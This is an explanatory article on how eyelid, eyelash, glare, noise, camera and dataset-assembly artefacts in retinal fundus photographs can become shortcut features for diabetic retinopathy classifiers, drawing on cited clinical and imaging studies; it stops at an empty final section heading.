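# Blinks, eyelashes and noise as shortcut features in retinal image classifiers

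## How a retinal photograph is taken, and how blinks, eyelashes and noise get into it

A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the back of the eye, taken through the pupil. It shows the retina, the blood vessels that cross it, the optic disc where the nerve leaves the eye, and the macula, the small central patch that gives sharp vision. Jackman and Webster published the first retinal photographs in 1886 and Carl Zeiss brought out the first commercial camera in 1926, according to StatPearls' *Fundus Camera* (2023), a reference article for clinicians. Screening programmes now use fundus photographs to look for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the small vessels of the retina. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared at least two computer programs, IDx-DR and EyeArt, to detect the disease from these photographs on their own.

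Retinal image classifiers learn from example photographs, which may also show a drooping eyelid, shadows from eyelashes or grain from the sensor. Marks or degradations that come from taking or processing the image, rather than from the retina, are called artefacts. If an artefact appears more often in photographs of diseased eyes than of healthy ones, a classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of disease. It is hard to establish whether retinal classifiers do this, partly because few studies have measured individual artefacts. Most have measured overall image quality or differences between cameras.

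### Two paths through one pupil

The pupil is the only opening into the eye, so a camera has to both light the retina and photograph it through the pupil. Reflections make this difficult. The cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, is much more reflective than the retina, according to *In vivo fundus imaging and computational refocusing with a diffuser-based fundus camera*. *Glare-free retinal imaging using a portable light field fundus camera* lists four reflecting surfaces, the front and back of both the cornea and the lens behind it, and identifies the tear film and the front of the cornea as the worst. If light entered and left the eye along the same line, glare would hide the retina.

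Fundus cameras get round this by sending incoming and outgoing light through different parts of the pupil. A mask shapes light from a flash into a ring, and a mirror with a hole in its centre reflects the ring towards the eye. The light enters near the rim of the pupil, then spreads out to light a round patch of retina. Light reflected from the retina leaves through the dark middle of the ring and passes through the hole in the mirror. Lenses then correct for the patient's short or long sight, and the light forms a round picture on the sensor. Most table-top cameras cover about 45 degrees, according to *Imaging retinal melanin*, a review of imaging methods.

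All this works only if the ring fits inside the pupil with room left in the middle. In the lecture *The Fundamentals of Ophthalmic Fundus Photography*, Buck, a working retinal photographer, recommends looking round the side of the camera at the patient's eye, because the whole iris glows when the camera is in the right position. If the camera is a few millimetres off, part of the ring hits the iris and doesn't enter the eye.

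A small pupil gives the camera less light and a narrower field of view (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Surface Glare Suppression in Retinal Imaging*). The pupil can shrink from 8 mm across to 2 mm, which cuts its area to a sixteenth (Menolotto, 2020, *Artifact Removal in Digital Retinal Images*). Buck recommends at least 6 mm for a traditional camera, which usually requires drops to widen the pupil. "Non-mydriatic" cameras don't need drops and can work with a pupil of about 4 mm.

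An ultra-widefield image covers about 200 degrees, most of the retina, and comes from a different kind of machine. The Optos camera sweeps a green and a red laser beam across the retina instead of using a flash. It builds the picture up piece by piece, so the colours are a composite of two wavelengths. An ellipsoidal mirror reflects the beams into the eye. Light that leaves one focus of an ellipsoid converges on the other, so a beam that pivots at one focus also pivots at the other, in the pupil, and can reach far around the inside of the eye. Menolotto notes that this type of scanner needs only a small part of the pupil for illumination and can use the rest to collect light.

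The wide view requires beams at steep angles, which have to clear the lids and lashes. Feng, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Artifact Detection in Ultra-widefield Fundus Photography*, report that the Optos camera also has a large depth of focus, so the picture often includes lashes and sometimes the patient's nose.

### Classifiers, labels and shortcuts

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a score for each of several categories, such as "diabetic retinopathy" and "normal". Developers do not write the rule it follows by hand. *Machine learning for retinal image analysis* (Engelmann, 2024) describes a machine learning model as a pipeline with adjustable parameters, which a developer fits to training data until it approximates the mapping from inputs to outputs. The training data are pictures with labels, which are the answers people have assigned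 to them. *BRSET* (Nakayama, Restrepo and colleagues, 2024) presents 16,266 photographs of Brazilian patients. One retinal specialist labelled every image for disease, anatomy and quality.

The usual measure of a classifier's success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random picture from the people with the disease than to a random picture from those without it, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Nakayama and colleagues report 0.97 for telling diabetic retinopathy from normal eyes in their collection.

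The AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks the photographs, not on the reasons for the ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drooping lid appears in 30% of the photographs of diseased eyes and in 10% of those of healthy eyes. A classifier that used only the lid would have an AUROC of ½ + (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.60, which is better than chance. Using the lid could also raise the AUROC of a classifier that already detects some signs of disease in the retina. The lid is a shortcut feature, meaning a property of the image that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the condition. It would not help the classifier at a clinic where an assistant holds every lid open.

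Shortcuts often arise from a confounder, a factor that influences both the label and the look of the image. The clinic can be a confounder if it treats sicker patients and has an unusual camera. Age can be another, since small pupils and cloudy eyes become more common with age and years of diabetes, as *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* notes.

### The artefacts one by one

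A half-closed lid blocks some of the light, so part of the retina is missing from the photograph. Buck's examples show a pale blocked area towards the edge of the picture. The upper lid tends to spoil the lower part of the image, because light reaching the lower retina comes in from above, where the upper lid and its lashes can block it. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section, takes time to scan, so a blink instead leaves a horizontal black stripe in the reconstructed front view, as *Wide-Field Megahertz OCT Imaging of Patients with Diabetic Retinopathy* illustrates. The scanner keeps recording lines while the eye is shut, so a longer blink should leave a thicker stripe.

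Eyelashes are thin and let some light past. In an ordinary fundus photograph they are far out of focus and appear as what StatPearls calls hazy veils. The Flaum Eye Institute's *Quick Guide to Successful Photos*, written for clinic staff, describes a streaky haze. In wide-field scans they look more like shadows, and *Artifacts in Optical Coherence Tomography Angiography* classifies them as shadows in wide-field scans of blood flow. In ultra-widefield images they appear mostly at the bottom. *Clinic-based ultra-wide field retinal imaging in a pediatric population*, a study of 107 eyes of patients aged 18 or younger, found that the upper lashes obscured the lower quadrant in 19% of eyes.

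Photographers hold lids and lashes out of the way with fingers, cotton buds, tape and metal specula, but these can also leave marks in the picture. Ozawa, Mori and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy of the Newly Invented Eyelid Clamper in Ultra-Widefield Fundus Imaging*, compared tape with a plastic ring that holds the lids apart, in 19 patients. The visible area of retina was practically the same, 4.32 megapixels with tape and 4.31 with the ring. But the ring sometimes blocked the temple side of the picture, and with tape the examiner's supporting finger blocked part of the nose side. (Others remove lashes afterwards with generative networks, as in *Joint conditional generative adversarial networks for eyelash artifact removal*.) A picture without lashes may therefore contain a different mark that a classifier could pick up.

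Stray light makes crescents and haze. When the ring of light clips the iris, which happens easily with a small pupil, an orange or bright crescent appears along the margin of the photograph. Buck calls this a light arc, and moving the camera the opposite way corrects it. According to the Flaum guide, a yellow crescent means poor alignment and a blue one means the wrong distance between camera and eye. A camera that is too near or too far also causes a general haze and loss of detail. If the pupil stays small, the image is dark. Tench-Norbal (2023), in *Taking good retinal images for DR screening*, says it is also blurred, and warns that a brightly lit room can make a picture overexposed at the centre and dark round the edge.

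Exposure depends on the patient as well as the camera. According to Buck, people with darker skin generally have a more pigmented retina and may need a brighter flash, so a fixed flash setting will underexpose some groups of patients more than others. Handheld cameras also introduce flash faults. *Diffusion Autoencoder for Unsupervised Artifact Restoration in Handheld Fundus Images* (2026) took its test set from mBRSET, a Brazilian collection of retinal photographs taken with smartphones, and an ophthalmologist verified that 197 images in it had over-exposure, under-exposure or flash artefacts.

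Blur can come from the eye moving, the patient drifting back from the headrest, or the photographer focusing badly, and the results look much alike. Buck says younger photographers tend to adjust their own eyes to the eyepiece without noticing, so the view looks sharp to them but the photograph comes out soft. Movement smears detail along one direction, while poor focus softens it in every direction, and both can affect the whole frame. Movement has a different effect in scanning cameras. The experimental line-scanning camera of Yang and colleagues exposes each strip for a thousandth of a second but needs about 0.4 seconds for the whole picture. Eye movement during that time hardly blurs a strip, but can put neighbouring strips out of line. In OCT, the same misalignment makes vessels appear to break and continue a little to one side.

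Dust on the lens leaves soft spots that, unlike any other artefact in this catalogue, stay in the same place from one patient to the next. StatPearls mentions smudges from a face, nose or lashes that touched the lens. Tench-Norbal adds saliva and fingerprints, and Buck adds tears. On the Optos machine, dust collects on the main mirror, according to Optos' *Troubleshooting Image Quality* (2025). The other faults on its short list are blinks, lids, distance, movement, reflexes and a nose against the facepad. A spot will mark the photographs of every patient at one clinic for some days, until somebody cleans the glass.

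Sensor noise is the grain in a digital picture. It arises partly because photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N, so the ratio of signal to noise is N/√N = √N. If the light returning from the eye falls to a sixteenth, the ratio falls to a quarter. Safety rules cap the light that may enter an eye, so the photographer cannot keep brightening the flash to make up the loss. Electronic amplification brightens a dark image, but it brightens the grain too. Noise has no particular shape or location, though it is most visible in the dark parts of the frame. A person looking at a whole photograph may not see it at all, which makes it a natural candidate for a shortcut that nobody would notice. There is also less data on noise than on the other artefacts. The quality labels in BRSET, for instance, cover focus, lighting, field, haze, dust and dirt,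 but not noise.

Compression comes last, when the camera's software saves the file. The common JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each. Strong compression leaves visible block edges and faint ripples beside sharp lines such as vessels. Nakayama and colleagues compare fourteen open retinal collections, and eight of them, including BRSET, consist wholly or partly of JPEG files. Converting a JPEG file to a lossless format does not undo the damage.

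### Cataract is a disease

A cataract, a clouding of the lens of the eye, also makes the photograph hazy, and a beginner could easily mistake this for a camera fault. Retaking the photograph gets rid of a lash or a crescent, but the Flaum guide says that nothing can be done about the haze from a cataract. It suggests photographing the front of the eye so that the doctor can see why the picture is poor. Tench-Norbal recommends referring such patients to an eye clinic. Unlike a lash or a crescent, the haze gives a classifier true information about the eye, although it is not evidence of diabetic retinopathy.

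Shi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of image quality on color fundus retinal images*, trained software to distinguish photographs spoiled by artefacts from those spoiled by disease. Their main collection held 1,439 good photographs, 512 spoiled by artefacts and 483 spoiled by disease: 220 cataracts, 118 blocked central retinal veins, and 145 eyes with deposits or clouding in the vitreous, the jelly that fills the eye. On held-out images the software separated disease from artefact with 93% accuracy. On 158 poor images from a Shanghai hospital the AUROC was 0.915, and the error counts imply 89% accuracy (the printed figure of 98.2% does not match those counts). Of the thirteen diseased eyes that it mistook for artefacts, seven had blocked veins, six had a cloudy vitreous and none had cataracts.

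The 93% may partly reflect a shortcut. Nearly all the training images came from a public collection taken with many cameras, but the 118 images of blocked veins came from the Shanghai hospital, all taken with one model of Topcon camera. A network could have recognised a good part of the "disease" group by the look of that camera's images. This is only a suspicion, since Shi and colleagues did not test for it.

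### How people grade quality, and how often images fail

An ungradable image is too poor for a grader or a program to assess, but people set that threshold differently. According to the review *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025), most collections use two levels, good and bad, while EyeQ, a set of 28,792 photographs, uses "accept", "usable" and "reject". In *Acquire Precise and Comparable Fundus Image Quality Score* (2024), each of 2,246 images has one of three grades and an average opinion score from 0 to 100.

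The written rules differ as much as the scales. Shi and colleagues call an image poor if artefacts or disease cover more than a quarter of it. BRSET's rules allow shadows at the edge if more than 80% of the picture is readable, and for focus, the grader must be able to see third-generation branches of the vessels near the macula. For images from UK Biobank, a large British health study, *A new polygenic score for refractive error* counts a picture as good if its features are identifiable over half the field. A photograph with 30% of its area in shadow from a lid would fail the first two rules but pass the third.

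Wang, Morano and colleagues (2026) report in *FunPiQ* that two teams labelled the quality of the same photographs from EyePACS, a large US screening collection, and disagreed on 11% of them. The paper attributes the disagreement to purpose, since a photograph may be useless for one disease but good enough for another. In one Chinese collection, for example, some images labelled "bad" were still fit for glaucoma screening.

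In routine screening, far fewer photographs are ungradable when the pupils are dilated with drops. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy*, which pools studies of diabetic retinopathy screening, reports that an average of 17.8% of images were ungradable without drops (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 24.8) and 6.1% with them (3.7 to 8.4). *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* reports that 846 of 3,164 undilated photographs (26.7%) taken in Liberia were ungradable.

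In data from Scotland's national programme, *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports that 7.6% of people had an ungradable image and no examination to replace it. These people had a mean age of 72. Of 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable, 1,013 had ungradable images again at the next screening. A blink would seldom spoil the images at both screenings, so a cloudy lens or a pupil that stays small is a more likely explanation for many of them.

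Image quality is generally no better in research collections. Wang and colleagues report that 42% of EyePACS images had some quality problem and 19% were unsuitable for diagnosis. Graders rated 4,110 randomly chosen UK Biobank photographs and called 2,741 good, 756 borderline and 613 poor, even under the lenient rule that required only half the field. *Suitability of UK Biobank Retinal Images for Automatic Analysis of Morphometric Properties* tested whether software could measure the vessels. Of 2,690 participants, 84% had at least one image that the program could process and 60% had at least one that it analysed adequately. Both shares fell with age.

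BRSET, whose photographers used dilating drops, looks far better. Focus was inadequate in 3.3% of images, lighting in 0.5% and field in 8.6%, and 0.3% had "artifacts". But "artifacts" there means only haze, dust and dirt, so the 0.3% is almost no guide to how often lids and lashes appear. A drooping lid would have to be counted under lighting or field, if it was counted at all.

The few data on ultra-widefield images all suggest that obstruction is common. Ozawa and colleagues cite a report in which lashes blocked about a third of the image even though assistants were holding the lids back. In the children's study, the patients with the fewest visible quadrants were the youngest, with a mean age of 6.9 years compared with 12 for those with complete images. *Many-MobileNet* (2024) describes a competition set in which 205 of 434 images are labelled "ungradable". The organisers needed both gradable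 and ungradable images for training, so this proportion doesn't show how common ungradable images are in clinical practice.

### Grading by software

Software can do the grading instead, but it mostly learns from human grades, including the disagreements between graders. Researchers most often use it to filter images. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* scored the quality of every UK Biobank photograph with a trained network and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, which left 130,360 images. Such programs are good at separating good images from poor ones. The program by Shi and colleagues reached 98.6% accuracy on held-out images and an AUROC of 0.997 at the hospital. However, a single score does not distinguish between a lid, a smudge and a cataract, so a study that relates the score to a classifier's errors can link them to image quality but not to a particular artefact.

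Pixel-level grading gets closer to the artefacts than whole-image grading does. Wang and colleagues had expert readers mark the good, usable and bad regions in 300 photographs labelled "bad" in their original collections. They then tested how well several programs found the bad regions. One of them, *EFIQA* (2026), looks for places where vessels should be visible but are not. It goes wrong at the fovea, the centre of the macula, which has few vessels even in a perfect picture. A successor by Wang and colleagues uses more of the area around each point and raised the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.913. A heatmap from an ordinary quality classifier, trained on whole-image grades, scored only 0.655. Such a classifier may correctly grade a photograph as bad and still locate the bad regions poorly. The maps also don't show whether a bad region is caused by the lid, a lash shadow or clouding of the eye.

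Feng and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, to recognise six specific faults in retinal images. They used 243 ultra-widefield images, taken without dilating the pupils, from a clinic of Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. The patients had sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that can damage the outer retina. One retina specialist, who saw no other information about the patients, marked which of these faults each image had. On a test set of 49 images, the network's accuracy was 98.0% for an obstructing upper lid, 93.9% for dark artefacts, 91.8% for an off-centre image, 83.7% for lashes, 83.7% for an obstructing lower lid and 77.6% for an image that was too dark.

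Before training, Feng and colleagues shrank the images from 4,000 pixels a side to 224, the same input size that Nakayama and colleagues used for their disease classifier. This shrinks a lash shadow 18 pixels wide to about one pixel wide. The network could still find upper lids, and to some extent lashes, so the information survives at an image size used to train diagnostic classifiers. Feng and colleagues did not test whether any such classifier uses it.

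The reported accuracies are uncertain because the test set had only 49 images, so each is worth two percentage points, and because the label counts are inconsistent. The specialist found lashes in 232 of the 243 images, which leaves 11 without, yet the breakdown of the test results lists 19 without lashes among the 49. If the specialist's count is right, a program that always answered "lashes" would be correct for about 95% of images, more often than the network. If the test breakdown is right, that program would score only 61%, and the network has learned something. The lower-lid result is weaker still. The lower lid obstructed 41 of the 243 images, so always answering "no" would be right 83% of the time, and the network, which missed six of the obstructed images in the test set, did no better. The upper-lid result is convincing, with only one error in 49 images.

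## How an artefact comes to be correlated with the diagnosis

An eyelash shadow can help a classifier predict disease only if it is more common in one group of patients than in the other. Suppose a clinic has photographs of 500 diseased and 500 healthy eyes, and a shadow appears in 30% of the diseased group and 10% of the healthy group. Then 150 photographs of diseased eyes and 50 of healthy eyes have a shadow, so 75% of the shadowed photographs show disease, compared with 50% of the whole collection.

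The AUROC of the shadow alone is the probability that it ranks a random diseased photograph above a random healthy one, with ties counted as half. The probability that only the diseased photograph has a shadow, which makes the ranking right, is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability that only the healthy one has it, which makes the ranking wrong, is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The remaining 0.66 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.27 + 0.66/2 = 0.60. The formula (1 + 0.3 − 0.1)/2 gives the same answer, as it did for a drooping lid with the same rates.

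Clinic B has the same number of photographs but the opposite rates, perhaps because its staff take more care with patients they know are ill. A shadow appears in 50 diseased and 150 healthy photographs, so only 25% of the shadowed photographs show disease. The AUROC is (1 + 0.1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.40, so a classifier that had learned in clinic A to rely on the shadow alone would do worse than chance in clinic B.

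Clinic A could not discover this by the usual method of testing the classifier on some of its own photographs, set aside at random before training. A random split makes the test photographs resemble the training photographs, including in how often they have shadows. If the clinic set aside 100 diseased and 100 healthy photographs, about 30 of the diseased and 10 of the healthy ones would have a shadow, and the shadow would again score about 0.60. Keeping each patient's photographs on the same side of the split would not change those rates, and a larger test set would only measure the 0.60 more precisely. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) notes that hospital-specific markers do not carry over to a new site, and tests its networks on other collections as well as on their own test split.

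The rates in this example are invented. Real studies have mostly counted unusable photographs rather than those with visible lashes, but they show how such an imbalance can arise through the patient, the clinic and the way researchers assemble a dataset.

### Through the patient

Older people have smaller pupils, cloudier lenses and more eye disease. *Distribution of Pupil Size and Associated Factors* (Kiel, Grabitz and colleagues, 2022) reports pupil diameters measured in dim light for 9,559 people aged 40 to 80 in the Gutenberg Health Study, a population study in Mainz. The median was 4.19 mm in right eyes and 4.12 mm in left eyes, barely above the roughly 4 mm that a camera needs without dilating drops. These figures correct for magnification by the cornea, so the pupils would look a little larger to a photographer. Pupils were 0.2 mm smaller for every ten years of age. They were also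 0.21 mm smaller in eyes that had undergone cataract surgery, so the surgery may make the eye harder to light even though it removes the cloudy lens.

People with diabetes also had smaller pupils than other people, even after Kiel and colleagues adjusted for age and other factors. The adjusted difference better shows how diabetes itself affects the pupil, but the unadjusted difference matters more for a shortcut, because a classifier trained on pictures and labels doesn't adjust for age.

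Part of the effect comes from nerve damage. According to the review *Imaging Modalities Employed in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, diabetes mainly affects the nerves of the muscle that opens the iris. Common dilating drops relax the opposing muscle, so they are less effective in these patients. Dilation therefore doesn't necessarily make everyone's pupils equally wide. *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016* reports a strong correlation between age and poor images both with and without drops.

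*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) shows how often photography fails in such patients. The study enrolled inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, between February 2020 and November 2021 and analysed 875 of them, aged 8 to 92. Assistants took two photographs of each eye without dilating the pupils, and IDx-DR graded them. If the software rejected the photographs, the protocol did not allow another attempt. IDx-DR gave a result for fewer than two-thirds of the patients.

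| Outcome | Patients | Mean age | Mean pupil diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No full set of photographs | 92 (10.5%) | 63.9 years | 2.65 mm |
| Photographs not analysable | 228 (26.1%) | 61.0 years | 3.49 mm |
| Graded by IDx-DR | 555 (63.4%) | 46.4 years | 4.28 mm |

Hunfeld and colleagues measured pupil diameter in only 141 patients because they added the measurement late in the study. Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm received a grade. The software also could not analyse the photographs of 61% of the 18 patients whose notes recorded that a cataract impaired the view of the right eye.

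Failure was also more common in patients with the disease the software was meant to find. The assistants could not get a full set of photographs from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. The right-eye figure, 32% of 68 patients, did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Of the 16 patients with macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, in the left eye, half had no full set and another 38% had photographs that the software rejected, leaving about two with a grade.

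These subgroups are small, and Hunfeld and colleagues tested one factor at a time, so their results do not separate the effects of age, cataract and pupil size. Patients without a grade also had worse eyesight. Poor central vision may make it hard to keep the eye on the camera's target light, but the study did not measure eye movement or look for shortcuts. Patients who often fail the quality check probably also supply many of the photographs that only just pass it. These could mislead the classifier, which never grades the photographs that fail.

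IDx-DR's grades agreed only modestly with those of ophthalmologists. Where the software gave a result, it matched a dilated eye examination in 54.2% of patients, overestimated the severity in 41.0% and underestimated it in 4.8%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28. Kappa was 0.25 when the software was compared with ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs. It rose to 0.54 when this comparison included patients without usable photographs, because the ophthalmologists and the software mostly agreed on which photographs were unusable. Haze or shadows could have pushed some grades up, but Hunfeld and colleagues did not test this. They point instead to the difficulty of telling mild from moderate retinopathy, on which specialists also disagree.

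Image quality also falls with age in the general population. Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), in *The German National Cohort*, ran four quality-grading programs on 203,493 undilated photographs of 48,460 adults. All four programs accepted 68.2% of the photographs. The gradable share was between 80% and 90% in people under 40 but 40.8% in the oldest group. Quality also depended on the order of the photographs. Staff photographed the right eye first, and 81.3% of participants had a usable central view of it, compared with 74.9% for the left eye. For the view towards the nose, the figures were 68.2% and 58.5%. The first flashes may have made the pupils contract, although Roa and colleagues did not test that explanation.

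*UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* (Warwick, Curran and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 6% of the participants photographed had no gradable photograph of either eye. Only 0.3% of participants had no gradable OCT scan from the same visits. Warwick and colleagues compared people who had good images of both eyes with people who had an ungradable photograph or scan of at least one eye. Those with an ungradable image were older, lived in poorer areas and were more likely to be male and non-White. Every medical condition studied was more common among them, and more of them took insulin or drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol. The comparison did not adjust for age, but a classifier can use the raw difference, so a network trained to predict diabetes or high blood pressure from retinal photographs could gain some accuracy from darkness and haze alone.

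Poor images are much less strongly linked to diabetic retinopathy in screening programmes than they were in Karlsburg. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* tested a handheld camera without dilation. A grader found 412 eyes ungradable, and 69.2% of these had a clouded lens. A reference examination found retinopathy in 23.8% of the ungradable eyes, compared with 21.7% overall. In the US programme described in *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, 799 patients with ungradable images had a dilated examination within a year. Of these, 2.6% had proliferative retinopathy, the advanced form in which abnormal new vessels grow, and 2.9% had macular oedema. The paper concludes that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common in this group, although milder retinopathy might have been.

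Blood sugar may partly explain the weak link. Poor control raises the risk of retinopathy, but *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports that people with ungradable images were older and had lower long-term blood sugar than people whose screening succeeded. Their age would raise their risk of retinopathy, but their lower blood sugar would reduce it. Of the people whose images were ungradable at first, 2,554 had a usable result at the next screening, and 13.9% of these had retinopathy. A poor photograph may therefore be a strong sign of retinopathy in a diabetes hospital but almost no sign of it in a screening programme, as with the shadow in clinics A and B.

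Networks can detect this kind of degradation. In *Detecting visually significant cataract using retinal photograph-based deep learning*, Tham, Goh and colleagues (2022) trained a network to find cataracts that had seriously reduced a person's vision, using only photographs of the retina. Its AUROC was 0.966 on held-out participants from the same Singapore study and between 0.916 and 0.965 in three other studies. Of the network's 178 false alarms on the held-out participants, 168 were photographs with moderate or marked haze from milder cataracts. Haze is legitimate evidence for a cataract detector, but in a retinopathy classifier it would mainly be a clue to the patient's age. The study shows that a network can detect this clue, but it does not show that retinopathy classifiers use it.

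### Through the clinic

Patients at one clinic share its cameras, staff and rules, so any of these can become correlated with disease if the clinic treats sicker people. *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (Müller, Koch and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary collection from two hospitals whose cameras produce different hues. One hospital treats mainly Latin American patients and the other mainly Caucasian patients. A network could predict ethnicity more easily from the hue than from the retina, and it could predict a diagnosis the same way if one hospital had more of the cases. Real collections can include many more kinds of camera. Müller and colleagues sorted those in EyePACS, the US screening collection, into 14 classes. They used only good or excellent photographs of healthy eyes, so selecting for quality does not remove the differences between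 cameras.

Different cameras also produce different faults. *Image quality comparison of AirDoc portable retina camera versus eyer* compared two handheld cameras in one diabetic screening programme. Lighting was faulty in 75.2% of the Eyer images and 40.7% of the AirDoc images, but focus was faulty in only 7.2% of the Eyer images and 20.4% of the AirDoc images. *From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) reports that 18.6% of Nikon photographs and 8.8% of Canon photographs in the Brazilian collection BRSET were inadequate. Most of the gap came from the field of view, and the rate of haze, dust and dirt was 0.35% for both cameras. If a hospital with many sick patients used the Nikon, a badly placed field could become a shortcut feature, but dust would not help a classifier predict the diagnosis.

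Whether a patient gets a full set of photographs can depend as much on the operator as on the camera. At Karlsburg, one nurse failed to get a full set from 15.8% of 474 patients and another from 3.3% of 212, while a medical student got one from all 86 patients. The software rejected the photographs of a similar share of each operator's patients, at 26.4%, 23.6% and 29% (the paper gives 26.1% for the student, but the count is 25 of 86). The student's share of unanalysable results fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but was 18.8% after a break of 196 days. Hunfeld and colleagues did not adjust for which patients each operator saw, or for the camera, although 40% of the 47 patients photographed with a Zeiss camera had no full set.

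Most of the Karlsburg patients were photographed with a Topcon TRC-NW400, without dilation. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports that, with the same camera model and also without dilation, only 4 of 1,996 images were ungradable, all because of cataract. The patients and the grading software were different, and Hunfeld and colleagues acknowledge that retakes would have improved their own results. The camera model is therefore a poor guide to the image quality to expect from a clinic.

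A screening programme's policy on dilating pupils affects how all its photographs look. England's programme dilates the pupils and takes two views of each eye, while Scotland's usually takes one view without drops. If a merged collection drew most of its diseased eyes from one country and most of its healthy eyes from the other, illumination could predict the label.

Some clinics dilate only the patients who need it, which could produce a less obvious shortcut. *Association between albuminuria and prevalent diabetic retinopathy in type 2 diabetes* describes this practice in routine care, and *Artificial intelligence-based quantification of retinal microvascular biomarkers from fundus photography* used it in a study of kidney disease. The dilated photographs come mostly from people who are hard to photograph, often because they are older or have cloudy lenses, so a bright, evenly lit photograph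 could become a sign of poor health. This is only a suspicion, because neither study set out to look for the effect.

The groups can also differ by date, as in autism research that collected cases and controls in different periods. The Karlsburg student's first week shows how much the photographs can change even when the room and equipment stay the same.

### Through the way researchers build the collection

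Selecting photographs can create a correlation that did not exist in the clinic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that blur affects 150 of 500 diseased photographs and 150 of 500 healthy ones, so it is unrelated to the diagnosis. The researchers keep all the diseased photographs because they are scarce, but discard 120 of the blurred healthy ones. Blur now affects 30% of the diseased photographs and 7.9% of the healthy ones (30 of 380). The AUROC of blur alone has risen from 0.50 to 0.61.

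Applying the same exclusion rule to both groups can still leave them unbalanced, because it may remove more people from the group that is older or has more cataracts. Selection rules also vary widely between studies. The kidney disease study excluded photographs with severe clouding, poor focus or substantial movement, and chose the better eye when a participant's images were borderline. The study of albuminuria (protein in the urine) excluded people whose images were ungradable in both eyes. *Analysis of retinal markers and incident amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* removed the worst 20% of UK Biobank's OCT images (13,444).

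*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, excluded 232 of 1,589 participants because eye conditions prevented adequate photographs. This reduced the share of ungradable images from 26.7% to about 17%. If a merged collection took its healthy eyes from a study with this exclusion rule and its diseased eyes from a study without it, clouding would be more common in the diseased group for that reason alone.

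Researchers also use quality filters to reduce shortcuts, but some degradation usually remains. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* discarded mainly very dark or very blurred UK Biobank photographs and kept those of moderate quality, including some from people with eye disease or other illnesses. This filter would not have removed a mild haze that was more common in one group.

Which photographs are filtered out also depends on who or what judges them. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, the software found 20.9% of 4,537 photographs ungradable for retinopathy and human graders found 13.1%. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of screening in practice, cites a wider gap, with 36% ungradable for software and 16% for humans.

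*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, another Indian study, found the opposite difference. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and the software only four. Cataract was present in 21 of the 50 eyes the humans rejected and in none of those the software rejected. Filtering a training set by the human grades would have removed many cloudy photographs that the software would have kept.

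Keeping every photograph can also tie image quality to the label. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* did no quality screening, and neither its software nor its human grader could mark an image as ungradable. A grader who has to choose may call a very dark photograph healthy because no damage is visible, or diseased to be on the safe side. Either habit, if consistent, ties darkness to the label even when the disease is equally common in dark and bright photographs, and a classifier trained on such labels could learn to treat dark photographs the same way.

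Merging archives can cause the largest imbalances. Even after clinics A and B were pooled, a network could use the eyelash shadow as a shortcut if it could recognise the clinic from the look of its photographs. The shadow would appear in 20% of both the diseased and healthy groups, so its AUROC alone would be 0.50, but the network could treat it as a sign of disease in A and of health in B. Together, the shadow and the clinic would give an AUROC of 0.63.

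Uddin, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Stage Pipelines*, found a more extreme case when they merged three public collections totalling 12,652 photographs. Almost all the photographs labelled "media haze", a clouding of the normally clear parts of the eye, came from the RFMiD collections, and almost all those labelled "cataract" came from the third, ODIR-5K. A classifier trained only on photographs with one of these two labels had a validation AUROC of 1.000. A perfect score is suspicious because a cataract is itself a clouding and the two can look much alike. Uddin and colleagues concluded that the network was recognising the camera. They did not isolate the property it used, but label and collection coincided so closely that almost any consistent difference between the collections could have separated the two labels.

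They then added photographs of eyes with other diseases, choosing the number from each archive in proportion to its haze or cataract cases. The AUROC fell to 0.983. Knowing the archive still gives some advantage, because a photograph from RFMiD is still very unlikely to have the label "cataract". If the numbers of cataract photographs, haze photographs and added photographs from each archive were all equal, the archive alone would still give an AUROC of 0.83 for cataract. The results within single archives are more convincing, because the source cannot help there. The AUROC was 0.987 for cataract in ODIR-5K and 0.954 for media haze in RFMiD 1.0.

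## How training turns the correlation into a feature of the classifier

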